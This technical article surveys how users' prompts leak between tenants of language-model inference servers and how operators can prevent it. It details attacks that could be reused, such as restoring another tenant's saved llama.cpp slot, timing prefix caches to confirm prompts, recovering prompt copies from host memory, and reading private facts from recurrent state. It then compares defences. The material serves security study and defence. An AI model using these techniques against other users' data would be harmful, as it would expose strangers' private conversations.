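The attack also needs many requests to arrive almost at once. At half capacity, a test for a 1,024-token text sent 51 requests within about 76 milliseconds, which might require several accounts if a provider enforces its limits second by second. The attack confirms a text the attacker already has, and Sun and Xiao do not claim that it can reconstruct an unknown prompt under load.

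### LLAnalyzer and the saved conversation

A saved conversation can reveal much more to a later user than a yes-or-no answer. Ibrahim and colleagues demonstrated this in September 2026 with LLAnalyzer, a set of tests for software that runs language models on people's own computers. They wanted to know whether running a model locally is enough to keep prompts private.

LLAnalyzer tests each part of the system separately and searches for a canary wherever a prompt might remain. The tests covered llama.cpp and two desktop applications, LM Studio and Ollama. They used four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on an Ubuntu computer with an 8 GB GPU.

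| Part tested | Access the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model file | Ability to supply a malformed file | No crashes or successful loads in over 12 million attempts |
| Server's host memory | A program under the same user account | Prompts from 11 of 12 earlier tenants |
| Application's files | A program under the same user account | Prompts in LM Studio's log; none found for Ollama |
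| Saved conversations | A valid key for the same server | 200 successful restorations in 200 trials |
| Prefix cache | A valid key for the same server | No overlap between cached and new response times |

llama.cpp's server gives each active conversation a *slot*, which holds its KV cache. If the operator enables slot saving, a client can tell the server to write a slot to disk and load it again later, which avoids repeating prefill. The server checks that the client has a valid key, but not that the saved slot belongs to that client.

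In each trial, tenant A told the model a secret and saved the conversation. Tenant B, who had a different valid key, then asked the server to restore it. This worked in all 50 trials with each model. B then had a model ready to continue A's conversation, but had received no readable text at that point.

B then asked the model to continue, and A's secret appeared in 126 of the 200 answers. Gemma and Qwen repeated it every time, Nemotron in 25 of 50 trials, and Phi-4 in one. Phi-4's low figure provides little reassurance, because B had already loaded the conversation and could have tried other questions.

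An attacker who knows or guesses the identifier of a saved slot can choose which conversation to retrieve, unlike at Cloudflare, where nobody could choose whose data they received. The flaw matters only if the operator has enabled slot saving and people who don't trust each other share the server. On 4 July 2026 the researchers counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers reachable from the internet, but they didn't check how many met those conditions.

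Their prefix-cache test needed no saved slots. Depending on the model, the average time to first token was 20 to 318 milliseconds for cached prompts and 786 to 2,998 milliseconds for new ones. The two sets of 50 measurements didn't overlap for any model, even when the client used a home internet connection to reach a distant server. In a simulation, they remained fully separable until random network delays varied by more than 100 milliseconds. The timing gaps are much wider than those Addagada measured on an A100, which fits the finding that slower hardware makes a cache easier to detect.

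### Prompts left in host memory

Ibrahim and colleagues found 13 or 14 readable copies of a prompt in the server's host memory right after the model had answered it. They traced the copies with a debugger. The server copies the prompt when it decodes the request, fits the prompt into the model's chat format and prepares it for processing. When text outgrows its space, the program copies it to a larger one and leaves the original behind. Freed memory goes back to the program's own allocator, which keeps it for reuse without clearing it, much as PyTorch does on the GPU.

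The researchers next ran 12 tenants' sessions one after another in the same server process and copied the process's memory at the end. They recovered prompts from 11 of the 12 tenants, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB.

They then modified the server to clear the KV cache and some of the memory that had held prompts. The number of copies fell to 78 and their total size to about 3.35 MB, a reduction of 69%, but the same 11 tenants' prompts were still recoverable because one surviving copy is enough. Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%, so at least on this small system, the difficulty was finding every copy rather than erasing them quickly.

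The researchers also found canaries in host memory when Qwen3.5-9B ran partly on the GPU. There were nine after one request and 16 after two more. In a separate check, nine remained after ten idle seconds. The server prepares the text on the CPU wherever the model runs, so even scrubbing the GPU perfectly would not have removed these copies. After the server stopped, the researchers found none in the memory that had belonged to it. That doesn't prove that anything had overwritten the physical memory, but Linux normally zeroes such memory before giving it to another program.

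In the test that produced the result for 11 of 12 tenants, the attacker is another program running under the same user account as the server, such as a browser extension or a code editor's plug-in. None of the 12 could have read the others' prompts by sending requests, so the result doesn't show a leak between cloud customers. The boundary between cloud tenants is much stronger, because they normally have separate accounts and often separate virtual machines. Ubuntu's default settings also stop a program from reading the memory of a process it didn't start, so the attacker might need administrator rights or a relaxed setting. In a data centre, these copies would mainly expose prompts to someone who had already broken into the server or obtained a dump of its memory.

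Prompts on disk last longer. The tested installation of LM Studio had the `logSensitiveData` setting switched on, and its log still contained readable prompts days later. After the researchers switched the setting off and restarted the program, new prompts did not appear in the files they searched.

### KV pages moved off the GPU

Large services also copy KV pages to host memory on purpose, because it is cheaper and more plentiful than GPU memory. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1*, a September 2026 post by vLLM's developers, describes a method called Hybrid HiSparse. When a page of a reusable prompt is complete, vLLM queues a copy to host memory while still using the original on the GPU. If the GPU later runs short of space, vLLM can immediately reassign the original page to another request, and the copy in host memory stays available for later prompts with the same beginning.

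Overwriting or scrubbing the GPU page therefore doesn't remove the data. The developers set aside 512 GiB of host memory for this purpose on their test machine. That would hold about 4.2 million tokens for Llama-3-8B, more than eight times what fits on one 80 GB GPU. A larger store can keep each customer's pages longer before new ones replace them.

The model server, not the GPU's driver, manages the space these copies occupy. It normally overwrites an old page only when it needs room, and vLLM's developers describe no separate step for erasing it. When the server process ends, the operating system takes back the memory. Some systems also move KV pages to solid-state disks, where a file can survive a restart and remain until someone deletes it. Even then, ordinary deletion may leave the contents on the disk until something overwrites them.

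An ordinary user can't read these copies directly but can detect them through timing if the server shares its prefix cache between customers, because loading a saved page is usually faster than recomputing it. Someone with access to the host or its disks could try to turn the keys and values back into text.

### What a recurrent state retains

Some newer models keep a fixed-size running state, called a *recurrent state*, in most of their layers. This state is harder to clear selectively than a KV cache. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues studied what remains in it. In Qwen3.5-2B, 18 of the 24 layers keep a recurrent state, and together these states contain 4,718,592 numbers whether the conversation has 100 tokens or 100,000.

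Each part of the state is a 128 × 128 table *S*. For a new token with key *k* and value *v*, the model calculates

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ.

α controls how much the old contents fade, and β controls how strongly the new value replaces the one stored under the same key. If α and β are both 1 and *k* has length 1, reading the table with *k* returns *v*, while reading it with a key at right angles to *k* returns what it did before the update. Old information survives until it fades or later tokens with similar keys overwrite it.

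A server can find and delete a particular sentence's entries in a KV cache, although later entries may carry traces of it. A recurrent state has no separate entry to delete, because every token's contribution is mixed into the same numbers. To remove a sentence completely from that state, the server has to discard the state and recompute it without the sentence, or return to a copy saved before the sentence was processed.

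Fu and colleagues assume that an attacker obtains part of this state while the server is caching it, moving it between machines, storing it outside the GPU or sharing it. They also assume that the attacker knows which model produced the state and has trained a classifier on other conversations with known answers. They took the state from models they ran themselves, not from another tenant.

The classifier received a coarse version of 8,192 numbers, about 0.17% of the state. In two runs, it identified a private fact with four possible values 84% and 89% of the time. It identified a secret word 43% and 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After 24 more turns about public topics, it still identified the private fact in 42% of cases, compared with 21% for matched conversations that had contained a different fact. From the comments of 300 invented authors, a similar classifier estimated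 age with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always choosing the middle age.

The classifier mostly chose from short lists, so these results fall far short of recovering a conversation. They show, however, that private information can remain after the conversation has moved on to another topic. The researchers also swapped the recurrent state between two conversations while leaving the KV cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the swap shifted the model's next answer towards the rule set in the other conversation. A server that cleared only the KV cache could therefore carry one user's instructions into another's session.

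The researchers also tried to infer a user's age without reading the saved state. Using an ordinary account on the host, they measured the power use of an entire A100 while a model in one MIG partition processed public text using a saved private state. Their age estimates had an average error of 7.8 years, against 11.3 for the same simple guess. In a test closer to a real service, where the attacker could send requests to the saved sessions, the error was 9.6 years. This side channel works only while the service keeps the session. The attack also took several minutes of repeated measurements per person and required the operator to let ordinary accounts read the GPU's power use.

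## How can leftovers be prevented, and who can check?

An H100 can write to its global memory at up to 3.35 TB per second, so overwriting all 80 GB takes at least

80 GB / 3,350 GB per second ≈ 24 milliseconds.

That delay hardly matters when a whole GPU passes from one customer to the next. Model servers still don't normally wipe memory between requests, mainly because it is hard to clear the right pages at the right moment while the GPU is busy.

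### What wiping costs

Wiping is slower in practice than peak bandwidth suggests. The programmer who reported slow reallocation on an A10 waited 300 to 400 milliseconds for 16 GB, which would take about 27 milliseconds at that GPU's peak of 600 GB per second. An H100 that fell short of its peak by the same factor would still wipe all 80 GB in about a third of a second.

An older paper, *EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019), reported much slower wiping, with 20 to 80 seconds needed to clear an entire GPU. It gives the 20-second figure for 512 MB in one place and for 2 GB in another, which works out at 25 to 100 MB per second. Even cheap graphics cards of that period could write tens of gigabytes per second, so the delay probably came from an inefficient way of clearing the memory.

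Between requests, a server can't wipe the whole GPU, because the memory also holds the model's weights and other customers' live conversations. It would have to clear only the pages that a finished request has returned. Suppose a server running Llama-3-8B handles 50,000 tokens per second, counting prompts and answers. Clearing each token's KV entries once would mean writing

50,000 × 131,072 bytes ≈ 6.6 GB per second,

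or about 0.2% of the H100's bandwidth. Ibrahim and colleagues' measurement on a much smaller machine, where clearing the KV cache changed response times by less than 0.6%, also suggests that the writing itself is cheap.

The bookkeeping is harder because a KV page is often not one continuous stretch of memory. If the server stores each layer's keys and values separately, a 16-token page for Llama-3-8B consists of 64 pieces of 32 KiB each, and a 1,000-token prompt occupies 4,032 pieces. Starting a separate GPU operation for each piece, at perhaps five microseconds per operation, would take 20 milliseconds, while the writing alone takes about 40 microseconds. A single kernel that works through a list of pieces would avoid most of that delay, but developers would have to maintain one for every cache format, including the recurrent states of newer models.

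The server must also time the wipe correctly. Wiping a page before the last kernel that reads it has finished damages a live answer, and wiping it after the next request's data arrives erases part of the new customer's prompt. Splitting prefill and decode between machines makes this timing harder. According to SGLang's documentation page *PD Disaggregation*, the decode machine by default reserves a request's memory before prefill has finished. A network card may then fill that memory without involving the processor, so the wipe would have to be complete before the decode machine gives out the addresses.

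A busy server may also reuse a page within milliseconds, which leaves no idle time for the kind of background scrubbing that NVIDIA's driver does. A prefix cache keeps a page's contents for as long as possible, so the server would wipe the page only when another request needs the space, which is when a delay is most disruptive.

### Erasing only the pages that matter

Fang and colleagues tried to reduce the overhead of wiping by erasing only the pages that seemed to contain sensitive data. Their design, EraseMe, adds a small circuit to each bank of GPU memory. The circuit samples the bytes passing through and counts how often different values occur. Software reads the counts and flags pages with high *entropy*, meaning varied, hard-to-predict data. The operating system then erases the flagged pages before another program receives them.

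They tested the idea on data that a document viewer had left in the memory of an AMD Radeon RX 470. An attacker ran text recognition on the recovered images, and the researchers scored how closely the result matched the original text, out of 100. Erasing the 20% of pages with the highest entropy cut the score from 80 to below 10. Erasing 40% made 99% of the information unrecognisable.

This shows that selective erasure can work for documents, but Fang and colleagues did not measure how much EraseMe would slow a GPU. The savings came from not erasing memory pages that contain only white pixels, since those pages reveal nothing.

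EraseMe would have to erase nearly all of a KV cache, because every token's entries look roughly equally random. It might also miss the prompt's token numbers. If the server stores each number in eight bytes, most of those bytes are zeros, so the page has low entropy even though token numbers are the easiest form of the prompt to turn back into text. A full wipe now takes well under a second, so an operator has little reason to erase selectively when a GPU passes to a new tenant.

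### Tags on KV pages

In August 2026, a few weeks before its GLM-5.3 leak began, Cloudflare described a check for mistakes in a shared KV cache. The company wrote that at its request volumes, "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly". Each physical page of the cache has a tag that changes whenever the server reassigns the page, and the server records which pages and tags each request expects. Before a supported decode operation reads the cache, the server checks the pages' current tags against this record and aborts the request if they differ.

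Suppose page 812 belongs to Alice and has tag 5. The server frees the page, gives it to Bob and changes the tag to 6. Because of a bug, Alice's request is still running and tries to read page 812. It checks for tag 5, finds tag 6 and stops. Without the check, the model could have continued Alice's answer using Bob's text.

Cloudflare measured the slowdown on a mid-sized model with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,000. With one to eight simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 0.38% to 0.79%, and the 95th-percentile latency, the delay that 95% of requests stay under, rose by 0.42% to 0.80%. The published slowdown measurements stop at eight requests, although the same post gives speeds for up to 64 on other models. A fully loaded server has many more pages to check, so its slowdown could be different.

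A matching tag shows that a page belongs to a request, but not that the request's data has been written to it. Cloudflare's post doesn't discuss this gap, but it seems to follow from the design. In the GLM-5.3 leak, the decode machine read pages that it had reserved for the customer's own prompt. Their tags would have matched, so the check would probably have passed even though almost all the pages contained older data. SGLang reserves memory early by default, so even a request that is working normally has unwritten pages for a while.

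Late writes would probably pass the tag check too. Alice's delayed data could arrive in a page that now belongs to Bob. The page's tag would still match what Bob's request expects, because the server hasn't reassigned the page again, but some of the contents would be Alice's.

It is unclear whether the tags were off for GLM-5.3 or were on and detected nothing wrong. Cloudflare switches them on separately for each deployment, and the August post doesn't list which deployments use them. It describes leaving them on everywhere as a goal. Neither Digital Matters nor KIberblick mentions the tags in its account of the leak.

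### Checksums on transferred data

SGLang's optional checksum tests the contents of the cache rather than its ownership. A checksum is a short number calculated from a larger block of data. One is calculated from the data the prefill machine sent and another from the data the decode machine holds. If the two differ, the data changed on the way.

Comparing checksums can catch some faults that page tags miss. It should catch a late write that damages Bob's pages before the decode machine calculates its checksum, but it would miss a write that arrives afterwards unless the server repeats the check.

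The checksum option would have caught the GLM-5.3 leak only if it covered every page reserved for the prompt. The prefill machine had written only one page, and a checksum of that page alone would have matched. KIberblick describes the option as comparing the transferred cache, which suggests that it covers only the written page, but that isn't certain. KIberblick also says that the option doesn't yet support every model architecture and is off by default because of its overhead, but gives no figure for the overhead.

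A more direct defence would have the server record how many tokens prefill has written for each request and refuse to read beyond that point. This requires little more than comparing two numbers. Together with page tags, it would cover both ownership and missing data, but late writes would still need separate protection. According to Digital Matters, Cloudflare's remedies include further hardening against timing problems in memory handovers.

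### Tracking each user's data through the GPU

Tags and checksums rely on the model server to keep accurate records, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Here is a GIFT* that an attacker may have taken over the server. They first demonstrated the danger by exploiting a known flaw in vLLM versions before 0.8.0 to replace the function that looks up a request's KV pages with one that always returned the first request's pages. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, both received an answer that began "Hello, Alice!" The GPU ran only its normal kernels, but with the wrong list of pages.

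Their defence, GIFT (GPU Information Flow Tracking), puts a small program called the monitor between the server and the GPU. The monitor runs in its own virtual machine and is the only software that can use the GPU. It handles a request as follows:

1. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with a key that only the user and the monitor have.
2. The server schedules the request without being able to read it, and asks the monitor to run each kernel.
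3. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them to the GPU and records which user owns that memory.
4. Before starting a kernel, the monitor works out whose data it would read and where the results would go. It refuses to start a kernel that would mix two users' data.
5. The monitor encrypts the answer with the owner's key before returning it to the server.

To protect leftover data, the monitor also blocks kernels from reading any GPU memory that has no recorded owner. In a case like the GLM-5.3 leak, the old pages would have been owned by other customers or by no one. The monitor should have blocked the read either way, although Shi and colleagues did not test that fault. They ran each experiment on a single machine, so the results also don't show how well GIFT would handle a network card writing into another machine's memory.

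A smaller gap may remain within a page, because GIFT records ownership for a whole KV page. If Bob's prompt fills half of a reused page, the other half could still contain Alice's old entries, even though the whole page counts as Bob's. If the server got the length of Bob's prompt slightly wrong, it might then read a few of Alice's tokens without the monitor detecting it.

Tracking is affordable because the monitor doesn't follow every number. One of the paper's examples is a kernel that adds a fixed set of model parameters to every row of a table, where each row belongs to one request. With *B* rows and *H* columns, conventional tracking would need

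7 × B × H

operations. GIFT's developers analyse the kernel in advance and establish that each output row depends only on the matching input row and the model's parameters. The monitor then needs only

2 × B + 1

operations. For 64 requests and 5,120 columns, that reduces the work from about 2.3 million operations to 129. The node's processor does this while the GPU is busy with earlier kernels. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that tracked data inside the kernels themselves and made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower.

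GIFT reduced vLLM's maximum throughput by up to 4.1%, and that of another server, DistServe, by up to 2.3%. GIFT-CC, a version that adds confidential computing, reduced throughput on an H100 by up to 6.7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding, a technique that uses little compute to draft several tokens and then has the main model check them. Most of that loss came from NVIDIA's encrypted link between processor and GPU. Compared with a server that already used confidential computing, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by at most 2.4%.

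Those figures may not include the loss of a shared prefix cache, because Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the optimisations they switched on. GIFT adds a random number to every token before encrypting it, so a server that matches prompts by comparing tokens couldn't recognise two identical prompts as the same. Even if it could, sharing one user's KV pages with another would break the ownership rule.

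GIFT also requires someone to analyse each type of kernel, partly by hand and normally with access to its source code. The researchers have done this for 29 families of kernels. Any server feature that changes a user's text on the CPU would need redesigning. GIFT is not designed to stop side channels.

### Separating prefix caches

The checks on ownership or contents don't prevent a timing attack on a shared prefix cache, because the server is reusing pages correctly. The simplest defence is to give each tenant a separate cache. A tenant's repeated prompts still run faster, but other tenants can't detect them by sending matching prompts.

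How much a service slows down when it separates customers' caches depends on the model and on how often different customers send the same opening text. Chu and colleagues found that full separation lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B. In a dataset of multi-turn chats, 31% of the cache was reusable within one user's requests and only 9% across users. In a collection of one-off tasks, the figures were 0% and 63%. Separation might therefore slow a chat service only a little, but it could greatly slow a service that puts the same long instructions before every request.

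SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, is designed to recover some of that speed by sharing only text that seems harmless. New KV pages start private. In the background, simple rules check for patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious personal information, and a larger model checks doubtful cases. SafeKV shares a page only after the page passes these checks, and makes it private again if other users start reusing it suspiciously. SafeKV reduced the time-to-first-token overhead of full separation by up to 41% and increased throughput by up to 2.66 times.

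SafeKV's weak point is deciding what counts as private. A bank account number is easy to recognise, but a paragraph from an unpublished contract may contain no names or numbers. If SafeKV shared that paragraph, a competitor who already had a copy could find out that someone else was working on it.

CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, works without judging the text. It records who created each cached beginning, flags it when several users reuse it suspiciously, and then blocks further reuse across users from that point. It achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than full separation.

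CacheSolidarity should stop an attacker who recovers a prompt piece by piece, because that attack needs repeated matches. It may be less effective against someone who tests a single complete text, since the first match could confirm the guess before CacheSolidarity reacts.

CacheSolidarity also saves effort by isolating prompts only when an attacker could tell cached and uncached response times apart. The gap between those times shrinks under load, but Sun and Xiao's timing of neighbouring requests still worked when a server was at half capacity. CacheSolidarity could therefore turn off its protection while that attack still worked. Full separation is less efficient, but it doesn't depend on predicting which measurement an attacker will use.

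### What customers and operators can verify

The table compares the defences. The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so they are only a rough guide to which defence adds the least overhead.

| Defence | Leak it addresses | Measured or calculated cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a GPU between rentals | A later program reading raw memory | At least 24 ms for an H100 | The next tenant in part; the operator fully |
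| Wiping KV pages before reuse | A model reading old, unwritten pages | Under 0.6% in one small test | The operator |
| EraseMe | Readable documents in raw memory | Speed not measured | The GPU maker and the operator |
| KV page tags | A request reading a page that now belongs to another | Under 1% with up to eight requests | The operator |
| Transfer checksums | Data that changes during a transfer | No figure given | The operator |
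| GIFT | Kernels mixing users' data or reading unowned memory | Up to 4.1% of throughput | The operator |
| GIFT-CC | The same, plus an untrusted host | Up to 10.7% of throughput | The operator; users can check attestation |
| Separate prefix caches | Timing another tenant's cached text | Up to 38.9% longer to first token | Customers in part; the operator fully |

A tenant who rents a whole GPU can check for leftover data by copying out uninitialised memory at the start of the rental. Finding only zeros shows that the memory the tenant could reach was clear at that handover, but it doesn't cover other memory or other handovers. Before leaving, the tenant can overwrite as much GPU memory as possible and delete files from the node's disks, but they can't do this after an unexpected crash.

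A customer who only sends prompts can repeat Fahey's two-account test for a shared prefix cache, through the reseller if they use one. They can also send canaries from one account and look for them from another, but they usually can't confirm that both requests reached the same GPU. Very long prompts are worth testing too, though a customer who triggers a real leak may end up reading a stranger's data. The operator can test for the same fault on a separate server containing only artificial prompts.

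Only the operator can see which pages a request used, whether prefill wrote them, and whether copies remain in host memory. It can also compare the cache's size with the longest prompt it accepts, and search for a canary across all its customers' answers. Customers have to ask whether the operator makes these checks. They should name the model they use, because an advertised defence, such as Cloudflare's page tags, may not be active for every model.

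### When an attacker controls the shared server

Attestation lets a customer check some of this without relying on the operator's word. In some services it covers the server software as well as the hardware, but it can't show that the software is free of flaws.

NEAR AI sells inference on open models inside protected hardware. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. On 8 November, the attacker could have observed every request being processed on that server, including those in confidential mode. The company doesn't state how many requests were exposed or whether the attacker copied any.

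From that server, the attacker reached other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure. They downloaded account details for about 100 users, as well as chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the protected environment. Logs also exposed the access keys of two cloud customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had accessed stored conversations or uploaded files from its private chat service.

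The attacker could see requests in confidential mode because the attacker's code ran inside the protected environment. A model server has to decrypt its customers' prompts to process them, and SGLang handled all of them in the same place. The hardware kept the host out, but it didn't protect one customer's data from code running inside SGLang. Wiping the GPU after each request wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could see prompts while the server was still processing them.

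NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential service so that anyone can verify what it runs. This helps detect an unauthorised change before start-up, but a server running the published version of SGLang, which contained the flaw, would presumably have passed attestation. The company fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced credentials and contacted the users whose accounts or agents it had confirmed were affected. It now plans to examine the inference software as rigorously as the protected environment around it.

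GIFT-CC addresses this weakness by leaving the model server outside the protected environment. An attacker who took over the server would find encrypted tokens, and the monitor would still block kernels that mixed users' data. Customers would no longer have to trust the roughly 3.6 million lines of code in vLLM and its dependencies, but they would still have to trust the monitor, a small Linux system and NVIDIA's software, including a driver of about 1.4 million lines. Shi and colleagues have built versions for vLLM and DistServe, but not for SGLang, the server NEAR AI was using.
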